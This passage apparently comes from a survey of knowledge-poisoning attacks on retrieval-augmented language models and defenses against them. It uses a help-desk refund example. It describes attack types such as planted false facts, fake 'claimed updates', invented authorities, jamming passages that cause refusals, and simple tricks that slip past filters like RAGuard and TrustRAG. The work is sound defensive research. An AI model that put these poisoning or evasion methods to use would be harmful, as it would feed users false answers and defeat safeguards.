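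The clean run is an imperfect control because it used whatever the retriever found, while Forced Exposure always supplied two passages supporting the correct answer. As a result, about a quarter of Qwen2.5-72B's correct answers under Forced Exposure were on questions it had failed in the clean run. A developer who copies the method can isolate the poison's effect by comparing the poisoned run with one that keeps the two supporting passages but replaces the six poisoned ones with fillers.

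### When one passage is enough

In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong instead began with attacks that had succeeded through a retriever, removed passages from the context, and had the model answer again. They kept the remaining passages in order and did not replace the ones they had removed.

As reported earlier, one poisoned passage was enough to reproduce 91 of 92 successful attacks on NQ. On HotpotQA, with five planted passages per question, one was enough to reproduce all 96 successes with Llama-3-8B and all 95 with the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. With Mistral-7B, one passage reproduced at least 94% of successes in every setting. An answer counts as a success if it contains the attacker's claim, even if the model goes on to reject it.

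"Enough" here seems to mean that the poisoned passage produced the attacker's answer when the model saw it with nothing to contradict it. In the HotpotQA runs with only one planted passage, that passage was sufficient in 57 of 60 successes. If the test had kept the other retrieved passages, it would have repeated the original run, and the figure should have been 60 of 60. The result shows that planted passages rarely depend on one another, but extra ones can still help the attacker. On NQ, 64 of 100 answers contained the attacker's claim with one planted passage per question, compared with 92 with five.

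Lee and Kim found that the wording of the extra passages also matters. They tested Qwen2.5-72B on 500 questions with either six varied poisoned passages or six near-duplicates. The varied passages hijacked 22.8% of the answers, and the near-duplicates hijacked 4.0%. But the model answered only 16% of the questions correctly with the near-duplicates, compared with 19% with the varied passages, and more of its answers were abstentions or drift. A benchmark that uses near-duplicates could therefore report a low attack success rate for a system that rarely answers correctly, although this comparison covers only one model.

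### Poison that needs true text to work

An attacker might also plant a passage that is harmless alone but misleading next to a genuine document. Suppose the company's policy excludes trade orders from refunds, and an outsider posts that any order of more than two items counts as a trade order. A model that combines the two may wrongly tell a customer with three items that they can't get a refund. Neither text contains that answer, so a filter that checks each passage for it would find nothing.

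Dahal and Xiong used a split-knowledge probe on 311 HotpotQA questions. They ran each question with four versions of the context, which contained both the legitimate passage and the planted one, only the legitimate passage, only the planted passage, or neither. The other retrieved passages stayed the same. They called a case strict if the attacker's answer appeared only when both passages were present.

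With Llama-3-8B, the attacker's answer appeared in 27 cases, of which 7 were strict. In 17 of the 27, the planted passage could produce the answer alone, which means many passages revealed more than the researchers intended. A different retriever yielded 2 strict cases. With Llama-3.1-70B, the attacker's answer appeared in 18 cases, none strict, even though ordinary PoisonedRAG passages misled both models about equally often.

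The attack seems to work rarely in these tests, on about 2% of questions for the smaller model and none for the 70B model. But the low rates may reflect the difficulty of writing suitable passages as much as any resistance in the models. A stronger model might be better at combining two facts and so more vulnerable to a well-made version of the attack, and the 70B model's zero does not rule this out.

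### Which kinds of correct text help

An earlier study, *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), explains why extra text protects a system in some tests and not in others. The team built contexts from three kinds of passage. Adversarial passages support a wrong answer. Untouched passages are the best matches from the original corpus, and are usually true but may not answer the question. Guiding passages are written to lead the model to the correct answer.

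A single adversarial passage made all six models do worse than they did with no documents. Adding more and more untouched passages alongside one adversarial passage barely improved the answers. Adding two or four guiding passages did improve them, most of all when the context held several adversarial passages.

*DenialRAG* also finds that clean text does little to counter a poisoned passage. Its attack names the correct answer and gives a reason to reject it. When the poisoned passage was the whole context, the attack succeeded on 87% of NQ questions with Mistral-7B and 86% with Llama-3.1-8B. With 19 clean retrieved passages added, the rates were 93% and 83%. Moving the poisoned passage from first to last among five passages also made almost no difference.

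Expanding the corpora in RAG Security Bench sharply reduced attack success, but each added text answered the target question directly, as a guiding passage does. If the help desk raised k from 5 to 20, the refund policy could still be the only retrieved chunk that contradicts the false review.

### Telling the model to be skeptical

Su and colleagues also tried a skeptical prompt, which told the model to rely on its own judgment if the context seemed wrong or misleading. It generally helped stronger models, such as GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, but sometimes made GPT-3.5 and the small Llama 3 model worse.

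Newer results mostly fit this pattern. In *DenialRAG*, a defense that adds skeptical instructions cut that attack's success on NQ from 69% to 19% with GPT-5.2 and from 79% to 18% with GPT-5-mini, but only from 89% to 86% with Mistral-7B. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, a similar warning made Llama-3-8B endorse the attacker's claim more often. With one poisoned passage per question, the share of answers that did so, as judged by another language model, rose from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on NQ.

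A one-line warning is easy to add, so it is worth trying, but the developer has to test it on the exact model in use. If the help desk later moves to a cheaper model, a warning that used to help could start to do harm. The warning also works best on facts from the model's training data, which do not include the company's refund period.

### Which models resist best

Researchers can compare models fairly without choosing the passages by hand if every model gets the same poisoned corpus and retriever. Zhang and colleagues did this for ten models in RAG Security Bench. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most resistant to targeted attacks, which is evidence that a model can do much better than its peers on the same poisoned passages. All ten were still substantially vulnerable. The team suggests that alignment training has focused on what users type rather than on harmful content in retrieved text.

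*DenialRAG* repeats the test with newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which is no longer the company's latest. Each attack planted one passage per question, and the test included only questions that the system answered correctly without poison. The table shows ASR on NQ for five attacks, labeled by how they present the false answer. AuthChain cites invented experts or institutions to support the false answer.

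| Model | Claimed update (CorruptRAG-AK) | Direct injection | Explicit denial (DenialRAG) | False authority (AuthChain) | Plain assertion (PoisonedRAG) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 77% | 50% | 89% | 87% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 84% | 88% | 83% | 56% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 86% | 84% | 73% | 49% |
| GPT-5-mini | 83% | 84% | 79% | 65% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 41% | 55% | 51% | 33% |
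| GPT-5.2 | 82% | 92% | 69% | 60% | 55% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 54% | 44% | 38% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 60% | 34% | 60% | 48% | 49% |

GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-4o under all five attacks, so a newer model isn't always safer. Averaged over three datasets, the four strongest models resisted every attack better than the four cheaper ones. The attack success rate was 30 points lower against the stronger models for the explicit denial, but only 12 points lower for the claimed update.

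The claimed update was the most effective attack on GPT-5.5 on all three datasets, and it reached 91% on HotpotQA. *DenialRAG* suggests that a strong model can check a flat contradiction against what it learned in training, but cannot tell whether a fact has changed since then. If so, the help desk is vulnerable even with an excellent model. A model should accept claims like "The refund period is now 90 days" from a company's documents, because policies do change.

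Progress against direct injection is also weak evidence of progress against false facts. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, the success rate of direct injection on NQ dropped from 92% to 54%, while that of the claimed update dropped only from 82% to 76%. On HotpotQA, direct injection fell from 99% to 57%, while the claimed update stayed at 91%. A developer who picks a model for its good prompt-injection scores still needs to test it with false facts.

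All these rates count any answer that contains the attacker's text, so they include some answers that mention the false claim to reject it. The true rates may be lower, especially for models that often discuss disagreements between sources.

Outdated documents can mislead a strong model even without an attacker. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on questions in four fields, where the model answered 92% to 100% of them correctly without documents. Outdated documents misled it on 74 of 83 medical questions, compared with 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in programming and 2 of 15 in policy. The last three samples are too small to rank the fields, but the medical result shows that a model can answer correctly without documents and still be misled by an outdated one.

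### Training models to weigh conflicting passages

These tests produce useful training data. Each item has a question, a context known to be sound or misleading, and the correct answer, so a developer can reward a model for answering correctly with either kind of context. The training set needs both kinds because a model trained only on misleading contexts could learn to ignore its documents.

*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) presents a method of this type called Knowledgeable-R1. It builds on GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt and each answer gets a reward R, here based on whether it is correct. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

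advantage = (R − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group)

Suppose the model writes four answers from a misleading document and all are wrong. Every reward and advantage is 0, so the model learns nothing from the question. Knowledgeable-R1 also has the model write answers without the document. If it writes four of these and three are correct, the method puts all eight answers in one group, with an average reward of 3/8 and a standard deviation of about 0.48. The correct answers get an advantage of about +1.3 and the wrong ones about −0.8. Training then makes the correct answers more likely even when the misleading document is in the context.

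The method also reduces the penalty for wrong answers from memory, multiplying it by a factor between 0.01 and 1 that changes during training. On one dataset, the factor settled at 0.01 within eight steps. This left almost no penalty for wrongly relying on memory, which may have contributed to the losses on sound documents in the table below.

The table gives accuracy on questions that take several steps of reasoning. The training data had equal numbers of correct and wrong contexts.

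| Model and documents | No extra training | GRPO | Knowledgeable-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, wrong documents | 13% | 27% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, correct documents | 66% | 78% | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, wrong documents | 23% | 42% | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, correct documents | 65% | 78% | 74% |

Compared with GRPO, the method scored 17 and 14 points higher on wrong documents and 2.5 and 4.3 points lower on correct ones. On single-step questions with wrong documents, it scored only 3 and 5 points higher. Both trained versions did much better than the original models on correct documents, so the method still improved performance there, but by less than GRPO did. According to the study, giving more weight to answers that use the document closes the gap on correct documents and keeps most of the benefit.

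Whether the method helps overall depends on how often the documents are wrong. With the Qwen figures, it gains 17 points on misleading contexts and loses 2.5 on sound ones, so it produces a net gain when more than about 13% of contexts are misleading. A help desk with a carefully controlled corpus would be well below that level, but it might still accept the loss if a wrong answer about refunds would do far more harm than an ordinary mistake.

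The training carried over in part to question sets that the models had not trained on. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, which mixes useful passages with distracting ones, both models scored about 4 points higher than with GRPO. On MuSiQue, a similar set, Qwen2.5-7B did about as well as with GRPO, and Llama-3.1-8B did 2 points worse. But distracting passages are much milder than planted ones, and the main experiments include no poisoning attack that was new to the model. *RAGuard* (2026), which trains the retriever on artificial poison to rank poisoned passages lower, has a similar gap and names a test against PoisonedRAG as its most important next step. Neither study shows how well the training would work against an attacker whose writing differs from the training set.

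Knowledgeable-R1 would also be of limited use to the help desk, because it teaches the model to fall back on memory, which doesn't contain the refund period. Given wrong documents, Qwen2.5-7B trained this way correctly answered 90% of the multi-step questions it could answer without documents, but 44% of all multi-step questions. The help desk needs a model that can choose between two conflicting passages, and the closest test in the study puts true and false evidence in the same context. In that test, Knowledgeable-R1 scored 1 point higher than GRPO with Qwen2.5-7B and 3 points lower with Llama-3.1-8B.

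## How defenses are tested and what proofs guarantee

Retraining a model to resist false passages requires access to its parameters, which many developers don't have. They can still change how the system treats retrieved text, for example by filtering passages, adding instructions or combining several answers. Testing such a defense on published attacks shows how well it stops them. A few defenses also have proofs, which cover untried attacks but hold only under stated assumptions.

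### How the main defenses work

According to Zhang and colleagues, InstructRAG prompts the model to explain how its answer follows from the retrieved passages and to use what it learned in training to judge whether they help. If the passages seem useless or harmful, the model should answer from its training alone. AstuteRAG has the model first write out relevant information from its training, then merge that text with the retrieved passages, and finally answer from the merged version.

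*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines a filter with a similar use of memory. The first stage sorts the retrieved passages into two groups by their embeddings, using K-means clustering. An attacker who plants several passages for one question usually writes them all with the same model and for the same purpose, so their embeddings lie close together, and TrustRAG treats a tight group as suspicious. It also measures how much wording the passages in a group share, and keeps the group if they share little, to avoid discarding clean passages just because one poisoned passage was grouped with them.

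In the second stage, the model generates text about the question from its own knowledge. It then compares this text with the remaining passages, groups the ones that agree, and discards those that conflict or are irrelevant. It bases the final answer on either its own knowledge or the passages, whichever it rates as more reliable.

Clustering does little against a lone poisoned passage because there are no near-copies to group it with. Zhou and colleagues tested this on HotpotQA with one PoisonedRAG passage per question and Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model. Clustering, the first stage of the defense, cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 68% to 54% on its own, while both stages together cut it to 13%.

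RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced, has the model answer the question from each retrieved passage separately. A poisoned passage can then spoil only its own answer. For multiple-choice questions, the system takes a majority vote. A vote doesn't work for free text, because "30 days" and "You have 30 days" would count as different answers. The system instead extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and drops the rare ones. The model then writes the final reply from the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages. To survive, a keyword must appear in at least μ answers:

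μ = min(αn, β)

Here n is the number of answers other than "I don't know", and the default settings for short answers are α = 0.2 and β = 3. If ten passages yield answers, a keyword has to appear in two of them, so one poisoned passage can't get "90 days" into the final step. But if only the refund policy, the returns FAQ and a false review yield answers, μ is 0.6 and every keyword passes the threshold, including "90 days". The threshold would give the help desk little protection on a question that so few passages answer.

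A newer defense works inside the language model, where attention lets the representation of each token draw on the tokens before it. A false review that comes before the refund policy can therefore influence how the model represents the policy. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2026) presents SDAG, a method that blocks attention between retrieved documents. Each document's tokens can draw on the system's instructions and on earlier tokens of the same document, but not on other documents. The question and the answer can still draw on all of them, so the model combines conflicting documents only when it processes the question and generates the answer.

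Dekel and colleagues tested three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. In most tests they put one PoisonedRAG passage directly into the context. SDAG substantially lowered ASR compared with ordinary attention, and with a single poisoned passage it consistently beat two other recent defenses. With several poisoned passages, combining SDAG with an existing defense worked best. SDAG lowered accuracy on clean contexts until the team briefly retrained the models to work with the new attention pattern. It also requires control over the model's attention, so the help desk could use it with an open model but not with a commercial model accessed through an ordinary API.

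### Results on RAG Security Bench

Zhang and colleagues tested InstructRAG, AstuteRAG, TrustRAG, RobustRAG and three simpler defenses. The first, paraphrasing, rewords the user's question before retrieval. A perplexity filter removes text that a language model finds improbable, which is often a sign of unnatural writing. A norm filter removes passages whose embedding vectors are unusually long. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on Natural Questions (NQ). In the JamOracle attack, a language model writes text meant to make the system refuse to answer.

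| Defense | PoisonedRAG, black-box | Prompt injection, black-box | CorruptRAG-AK | JamInject (refusal) | JamOracle (refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 94% | 88% | 85% | 87% |
| Perplexity filter | 60% | 94% | 89% | 85% | 88% |
| Norm filter | 61% | 94% | 89% | 85% | 87% |
| Paraphrasing | 62% | 93% | 83% | 88% | 97% |
| InstructRAG | 57% | 41% | 62% | 7% | 0% |
| AstuteRAG | 58% | 42% | 69% | 8% | 1% |
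| RobustRAG | 31% | 28% | 26% | 53% | 11% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 3% | 4% | 1% | 1% |

The perplexity and norm filters change almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the variety of texts in a large corpus, which makes it hard to find one threshold that separates poisoned texts from clean ones. Attackers also gain nothing from long vectors when the system uses cosine similarity, so the norm filter has little to detect.

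InstructRAG and AstuteRAG stop most refusal attacks but do much less against false facts. InstructRAG cuts JamOracle's success rate from 87% to 0% but leaves PoisonedRAG's at 57%. This is likely because a passage that only discourages an answer gives the model nothing to build an explanation on, so the model answers from memory. A false passage that says the refund period is 90 days, however, supports a coherent explanation of that answer.

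The effect of these instructions also depends on the model. In tests by Zhou and colleagues with one planted passage per question, InstructRAG cut the success rate of prompt injection on HotpotQA from 95% to 27% with Llama-3.1-8B but raised it from 49% to 64% with Mistral-Nemo.

RobustRAG does better than these two defenses against false facts, even though Xiang and colleagues designed it on the main assumption that most of the useful passages are clean, and PoisonedRAG's texts fill 96% of the context here. Its final step may help, because the model writes its reply from a list of keywords and can draw on memory to choose among them. RobustRAG's results on refusal attacks are harder to interpret, because it sometimes refuses even without an attack. On the version of NQ with 30 correct texts added per question, a third refusal attack, JamOpt, succeeded 1% of the time without a defense and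 11% with RobustRAG. The retriever returned almost no poisoned text in that test, so most of the 11% must be ordinary refusals that the benchmark counted as successful attacks.

TrustRAG has the best results in the table. Across all seven targeted attacks on NQ, it held ASR between 3% and 6%, while the system answered 68% to 72% of the questions correctly. These rates depend partly on how the benchmark judges an answer, but TrustRAG's lead over the other defenses is very large.

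### Why TrustRAG's results are weaker than they look

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that TrustRAG offers only limited protection, mainly because it reduces accuracy. The system answered 82% of the NQ questions correctly without an attack or a defense, so TrustRAG's score of about 70% is a moderate loss. The loss is much larger on other datasets. On HotpotQA, accuracy fell from 92% without an attack or a defense to between 56% and 61% with TrustRAG under targeted attacks. On SQuAD, it fell from 93% to between 47% and 53%.

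The cause, found in the system's logs, was that TrustRAG's first stage often discarded all five retrieved passages, even when all were clean. On the original NQ corpus, it removed only 1% to 10% of clean passages under targeted attacks, but on the version with five correct texts added per question, it removed 78% to 98%.

The added texts explain some of this. They all begin with the target question, so they resemble one another as planted passages do, and a filter that detects this resemblance will remove them. But TrustRAG also removes ordinary text. In the Phantom tests on the original corpora, where the system retrieved no poisoned passages, TrustRAG discarded 26% of the clean passages on NQ and 50% on MS MARCO.

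The next table shows how often each system answered correctly under CorruptRAG-AK as the corpus gained correct texts.

| Corpus | No defense | InstructRAG | AstuteRAG | RobustRAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 4% | 37% | 23% | 46% | 70% |
| NQ, 5 correct texts added per question | 36% | 71% | 70% | 72% | 71% |
| NQ, 30 correct texts added per question | 74% | 82% | 83% | 79% | 71% |

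The other systems improve as the corpus improves, while TrustRAG stays near 70%. On the largest corpus, the undefended system gave more correct answers than TrustRAG under all 13 attacks. This suggests that on NQ, TrustRAG answers mostly from memory rather than from the documents.

Zhou and colleagues' results help explain why such a defense can still look good. On NQ, Mistral-Nemo and Llama-3.1-8B both answered 70% of questions correctly without any documents, and 69% and 71%, respectively, with ordinary retrieval. A defense could therefore discard every retrieved passage on this dataset and lose almost no accuracy. In the same study, TrustRAG with Mistral-Nemo did not reduce accuracy on clean documents even on HotpotQA, where retrieval did help, so the size of the loss seems to depend on the model and the setup.

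The help desk's model can't answer from memory, so if TrustRAG discards the refund policy and the returns FAQ because they agree too closely, the model can only guess or abstain. A developer can check how much a test depends on memory by running the questions with retrieval turned off. If the model still answers most of them correctly, the test can't show whether a defense preserves the benefit of the documents.

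### A simple certificate

For some questions, developers can prove that no attack within a stated limit can change the answer. Such a proof is called a certificate. The simplest kind uses a majority vote.

Suppose the help desk retrieves ten passages and the model answers the refund question from each one alone. Seven answers are "30 days", and three are abstentions. An attacker then replaces m of the seven supporting passages with poisoned ones, all of which lead to "90 days". The correct answer now has 7 − m votes and the false one has m, so the correct answer wins if

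7 − m > m

This holds up to m = 3, when the correct answer wins four to three. With m = 4, the attacker wins by the same margin. The wording of the poisoned passages makes no difference, because each one controls only one vote. The attacker also can't do better by replacing the abstaining passages, since that would leave all seven correct votes in place.

If the clean passages disagree, the margin shrinks. Let a be the number of votes for the leading answer and b the number for the runner-up. Each replacement can take one vote from the leader and give one to the runner-up, so the leader is safe as long as

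a − m > b + m, or m < (a − b) / 2

If two of the three abstaining passages were old documents that say "14 days", then a = 7 and b = 2, and the certificate would hold for only two replacements.

An attacker who can add passages but not alter existing ones is weaker. Each added passage pushes out the lowest-ranked one. If the three abstaining passages rank last, the first three poisoned passages replace them, making the vote seven to three. A fourth makes it six to four, and a fifth produces a tie. The refund answer would then survive four added passages, compared with three replaced ones.

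A certificate shows that an answer is stable, but a stable answer can still be wrong. If seven outdated documents contained "14 days", that answer would be just as hard to change.

### What RobustRAG guarantees

RobustRAG extends this reasoning to answers in free text. For a given question, the guarantee is a minimum score τ, such that

score of the system's answer ≥ τ

for every set of poisoned passages within the limit. The limit is the number of retrieved passages that the attacker controls. Within it, the attacker can write anything, place the passages at any rank, and know everything about the system, including the defense. For short answers, the score is 1 if the reply contains the correct answer and 0 if it doesn't. Certified accuracy is therefore the share of test questions for which the system provably gives the correct answer whatever the attacker does.

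To certify a question, the procedure sorts the keywords in the clean passages that would remain after an attack by count. Some keywords are common enough to pass the threshold whatever the attacker does, and some are too rare to pass even with the attacker's help. The attacker can affect only those in between. The model writes a final reply for every combination of these borderline keywords, and the procedure certifies the question only if all the replies are correct. Fifteen borderline keywords give 32,768 combinations, and if there are more than fifteen, the procedure treats the question as uncertified without testing them.

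A second version of RobustRAG builds its answer one token at a time. At each step, the model reads each passage separately, and RobustRAG adds up the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. A probability can't exceed 1, so one poisoned passage can change the gap between the two leading tokens by at most 1. If "30" has a total of 6.2 and "14" has 1.1, a single poisoned passage can't change the choice.

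Xiang and colleagues tested both versions on 100 questions per dataset, with ten passages from Google Search for each question. RealtimeQA contains questions about current events. The table gives results for Mistral-7B with one poisoned passage among the ten.

| Test | Accuracy without attack | Certified, one passage added | Certified, one passage replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 81% | 71% | 59% |
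| RealtimeQA, keywords | 71% | 38% | 28% |
| RealtimeQA, token by token | 62% | 37% | 23% |
| NQ, keywords | 61% | 26% | 20% |
| NQ, token by token | 62% | 29% | 13% |

With Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, certified accuracy against one added passage was similar, at 69% to 70% for multiple choice, 31% to 38% for RealtimeQA and 31% to 37% for NQ. An ordinary RAG system has a certified accuracy of zero, because nothing limits the effect of one passage on its answer. The RealtimeQA results are more relevant to the help desk than most NQ results, because the models had very little knowledge of the subject. Without documents, Llama 2 answered only 2% of the short-answer questions correctly.

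The guarantee holds only if the attacker controls no more of the retrieved passages than the limit allows. Certified accuracy falls as the limit rises and reaches zero at five passages out of ten. Xiang and colleagues consider a small limit realistic for web search, where an attacker is unlikely to take over most of the top results. They recommend pairing RobustRAG, which cannot keep poisoned passages out of the results, with a defense that acts during retrieval.

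A help desk could enforce the limit by letting customers write only reviews and never passing more than one review to the model. An outsider could then control at most one passage. This would not protect against a compromised employee account or a poisoned manual.

The correct answer must also appear in more passages than the attacker controls. Google Search often returns several pages that answer the same question, but the help desk may have only one refund policy. If only the policy gives "30 days" and the model abstains on the other nine passages, one added poisoned passage ties the vote and no certificate is possible. Questions that require facts from several passages are also a problem, because no single passage contains the whole answer. Xiang and colleagues leave those questions to future work.

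Developers can certify a test set but not a live question, because the procedure needs the correct answer and a set of passages known to be clean. An operator has neither when a customer writes in. The defense itself can run on live questions, though in tests with Mistral-7B, answers took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as with ordinary RAG.

### Fixed attacks, adaptive attacks and proofs

A test with a fixed attack uses poisoned passages written without regard to the defense. It sets an upper limit on the system's robustness, because a better attack might do more damage. A proof sets a lower limit, which can be far below the upper one. With Mistral-7B on NQ and one poisoned passage out of ten, the keyword version of RobustRAG answered 64% of questions correctly under a PoisonedRAG-style attack and 62% under prompt injection, but its certified accuracy was 26%. Its accuracy against the best possible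 attack of this size is therefore between about 26% and 62%.

An adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defense, can bring the upper limit closer to the true value. Most of the defenses in RAG Security Bench have no proof, so adaptive tests are the best available evidence of how well they would withstand a determined attacker. According to Xiang and colleagues, stronger adaptive attacks have disproved claims made about many defenses across AI security, usually because the original tests used attacks that were too weak.

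The choice of poisoned passages can affect how well an attack works even when the attacker doesn't know the defense. Dekel and colleagues found that attacks worked better when the poisoned passages were closer in meaning to the clean ones in the same context. An attacker could learn which clean passages a system uses from the sources it cites. In most of their tests, the team chose poisoned passages at random from a prepared set, so the results probably understate what such an attacker could do.

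Researchers sometimes design adaptive attacks against their own defenses. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter called RAGuard, unrelated to the retriever-training method of the same name. The filter retrieves more passages than the model needs, then removes any that have unusual perplexity in either half or match the question suspiciously well. The team designed two adaptive attacks and reports that the filter withstood both.

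An outside test of the same filter had a very different result. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) rebuilt RAGuard and found that it missed 19% of PoisonedRAG's own passages for NQ. They then changed only one thing, deleting the copy of the target question at the start of each passage. The filter now missed 76%, and the system still retrieved 93% of the altered passages for their target questions, so an attacker would lose little retrieval by evading the filter this way. The original code might behave somewhat differently from the rebuilt version, but the first round of tests should have included a change this simple.

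Kumar and Sahaym also tested TrustRAG's clustering stage on poisoned medical documents. It caught all of them at first, but missed 83% after the team changed the documents' length. TrustRAG's second stage might still reject the false text, so the attack success rate against the full system could be lower, but the system would rely more on the model's memory. The team's own learned detector missed 97.7% of poisoned documents from an attacker who knew how it worked.

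Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations of defenses and found that only three report even the simplest of these checks, a test without the copied question. In two of those, the filter's performance dropped sharply. The third describes the test, but its published code contains no way to run it.

A mathematical guarantee can also depend on the attack. Cheng and colleagues prove a lower limit on the accuracy of a system that uses their RAGuard filter, but that limit depends on the miss rates of the filter's three checks. The formula multiplies these rates together, which is safe only if the checks fail independently. Two of the checks rely on perplexity, so fluent text could pass both for the same reason. The formula also uses the poisoned share of the whole corpus as the chance that a retrieved passage is poisoned. In PoisonedRAG's test on NQ, however, poisoned passages were a tiny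 share of the corpus but filled nearly the whole context.

RobustRAG's certificate assumes only a maximum number of poisoned passages, so it doesn't depend on an estimate of how well a detector works. Within that limit, it holds for any text an attacker could write. A developer who reads that a defense is "provably robust" should therefore check which quantities the proof assumes and whether an attacker could change them.

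## What counts as a successful attack

An attack success rate (ASR) depends on the rule for scoring answers. Two teams can apply different rules to the same answers and reach opposite conclusions about a defense.

### Three ways to score an answer

String matching takes the least effort. In the simplest version, a program counts an attack as successful if the answer contains the attacker's text. A stricter version also requires that the correct answer be absent. Alternatively, a second language model can act as a judge, using the question, the attacker's claim and the answer to classify whether the answer endorses the claim. In a human audit, people make that judgment, ideally without knowing which system produced the answer. Audits are slow, so researchers mostly use them to check a faster method on a sample.

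Suppose the help desk retrieves the false review and replies, "One review mentions 90 days, but our policy allows 30 days." The customer gets the right answer, but simple string matching counts the reply as a successful attack because it contains "90 days". The stricter rule scores this reply correctly but misjudges others.

| Reply | Contains "90 days" | Contains "90 days" but not "30 days" | Endorses 90 days |
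|---|---|---|---|
| "You have 90 days." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "One review mentions 90 days, but our policy allows 30 days." | Yes | No | No |
| "One review mentions 90 days, but I can't confirm that." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "The limit was 30 days and is now 90 days." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "You have ninety days." | No | No | Yes |

*PURPOSE* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that was asked where the mitochondria are in a sperm cell. The correct answer was "midpiece" and the attacker's was "head and midpiece". The system endorsed the attacker's answer, but the attack counted as a failure under the stricter rule because "head and midpiece" contains "midpiece".

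False updates cause the same problem. He (2026), in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, tested a system that answers questions about UK building regulations. An attack counted as successful only if the answer contained the attacker's value, contained none of the correct values and was not a refusal. In three cases, He planted a fake amendment dated 2026. All 18 answers gave the false value as the current requirement, but none counted as a successful attack because they also quoted the old value. The scoring rule marked 10 of the 18 as fully correct. One answer gave 800 mm as the 2019 width for an escape stair and 900 mm as its replacement, so a reader would have used the false figure.

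A developer who uses the stricter rule could therefore miss claimed updates, the attack that GPT-5.5 resisted least in the *DenialRAG* tests.

### Answers that accept both claims

Some answers accept the attacker's claim only in part. Wang and colleagues asked one system when the first cable was laid under the English Channel, and it answered that 1850 (the correct date) and 1851 (the attacker's) were both right, depending on the meaning of "laid". Their model judge therefore assigns one of four labels: the answer supports only the correct claim, supports only the attacker's, treats both as plausible, or supports neither. A strict ASR counts only answers that support the attacker's claim alone, while an inclusive ASR also counts those that treat both claims as plausible.

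The choice matters most for systems that discuss conflicts between sources. MADAM-RAG is a defense in which several copies of a model debate the retrieved documents. With DeepSeek-V3.2 on Natural Questions (NQ), the team's attack had a strict ASR of 39% and an inclusive ASR of 64% against this defense. Both figures were 82% without the defense. The defense therefore cut the attack's success rate by about half under the strict measure, but by less than a quarter under the inclusive one, which also counts hedged answers as successes.

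The team also counts hedged answers as correct, which is why accuracy in the MADAM-RAG test was 55% even though the inclusive ASR was 64%. A quarter of the answers were hedged, so only 30% supported the correct answer alone.

### How far to trust a model judge

Most published checks of model judges look reassuring. The judge in *PURPOSE* matched manual labels on 293 of 300 answers. The judge in *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) was right on 98% of 150 answers, and the judge in *CamoDocs* (2026) matched human labels 96% of the time on whether an answer conveyed the correct fact. Lu and colleagues had three researchers label 300 answers, and their judge's labels differed from the majority's on 15. These errors partly canceled out, so the judge-based ASR was within three percentage points of the human-based ASR on all three datasets.

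A judge's errors can also consistently inflate the attack success rate (ASR). In a sample of 100 answers for *Cordon-MAS* (2026), the judge and the human annotators disagreed twice. Both times, the answer hedged the false claim with wording such as "some studies suggest", and the judge labeled it an endorsement while the annotators labeled it unclear. The study therefore treats its ASR as an upper bound.

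In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong found much lower agreement. Their judge, GPT-4o-mini, matched human labels for endorsement on 64 of 95 answers. It could reply "yes", "no" or "uncertain". It replied "uncertain" on 26 answers and matched the human labels on 64 of the other 69. The sample contained extra difficult cases, such as answers whose label had changed when the team added a defense, so 64 of 95 is not an estimate of the judge's accuracy on ordinary answers.

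Replies that are hard to label as successful or failed attacks deserve attention because they often determine which defense looks best. A reply of "You have 90 days" gets the same label under almost any rule, but the label for a long answer that weighs two sources may depend on the rule. Some defenses produce many more of these long answers than others.

Changing the scoring rule does not always change the conclusion. Dekel and colleagues scored SDAG, their method of blocking attention between documents, first by string matching and then with a model judge. SDAG beat ordinary attention under both rules, usually by more with the model judge.

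### Four runs for each question

A defense can cause false answers as well as prevent them. Suppose the help desk's model normally ignores the false review because the refund policy contradicts it. If a new filter discards the policy and keeps the review, the model may start to answer "90 days". A test that includes only attacks that worked before the defense was added would not detect this.

To catch such cases, Dahal and Xiong answer every question four times: with clean and with poisoned retrieval, each with and without the defense. The question, the attacker's claim, the model and its settings stay the same. An answer is positive if it meets the chosen test for the attacker's claim, which can be string matching or judged endorsement. With poisoned retrieval, an attack is prevented if the answer is positive without the defense and negative with it. It is introduced if the answer is negative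 without the defense and positive with it. If P and J are the shares of all questions with prevented and introduced attacks, the net reduction is

N = P − J

The team also measures the change on clean questions:

H = (positive share with the defense) − (positive share without it), both with clean retrieval

A good defense has a high N and an H near or below zero. A positive H means the attacker's claim appears more often even when no one has poisoned the corpus.

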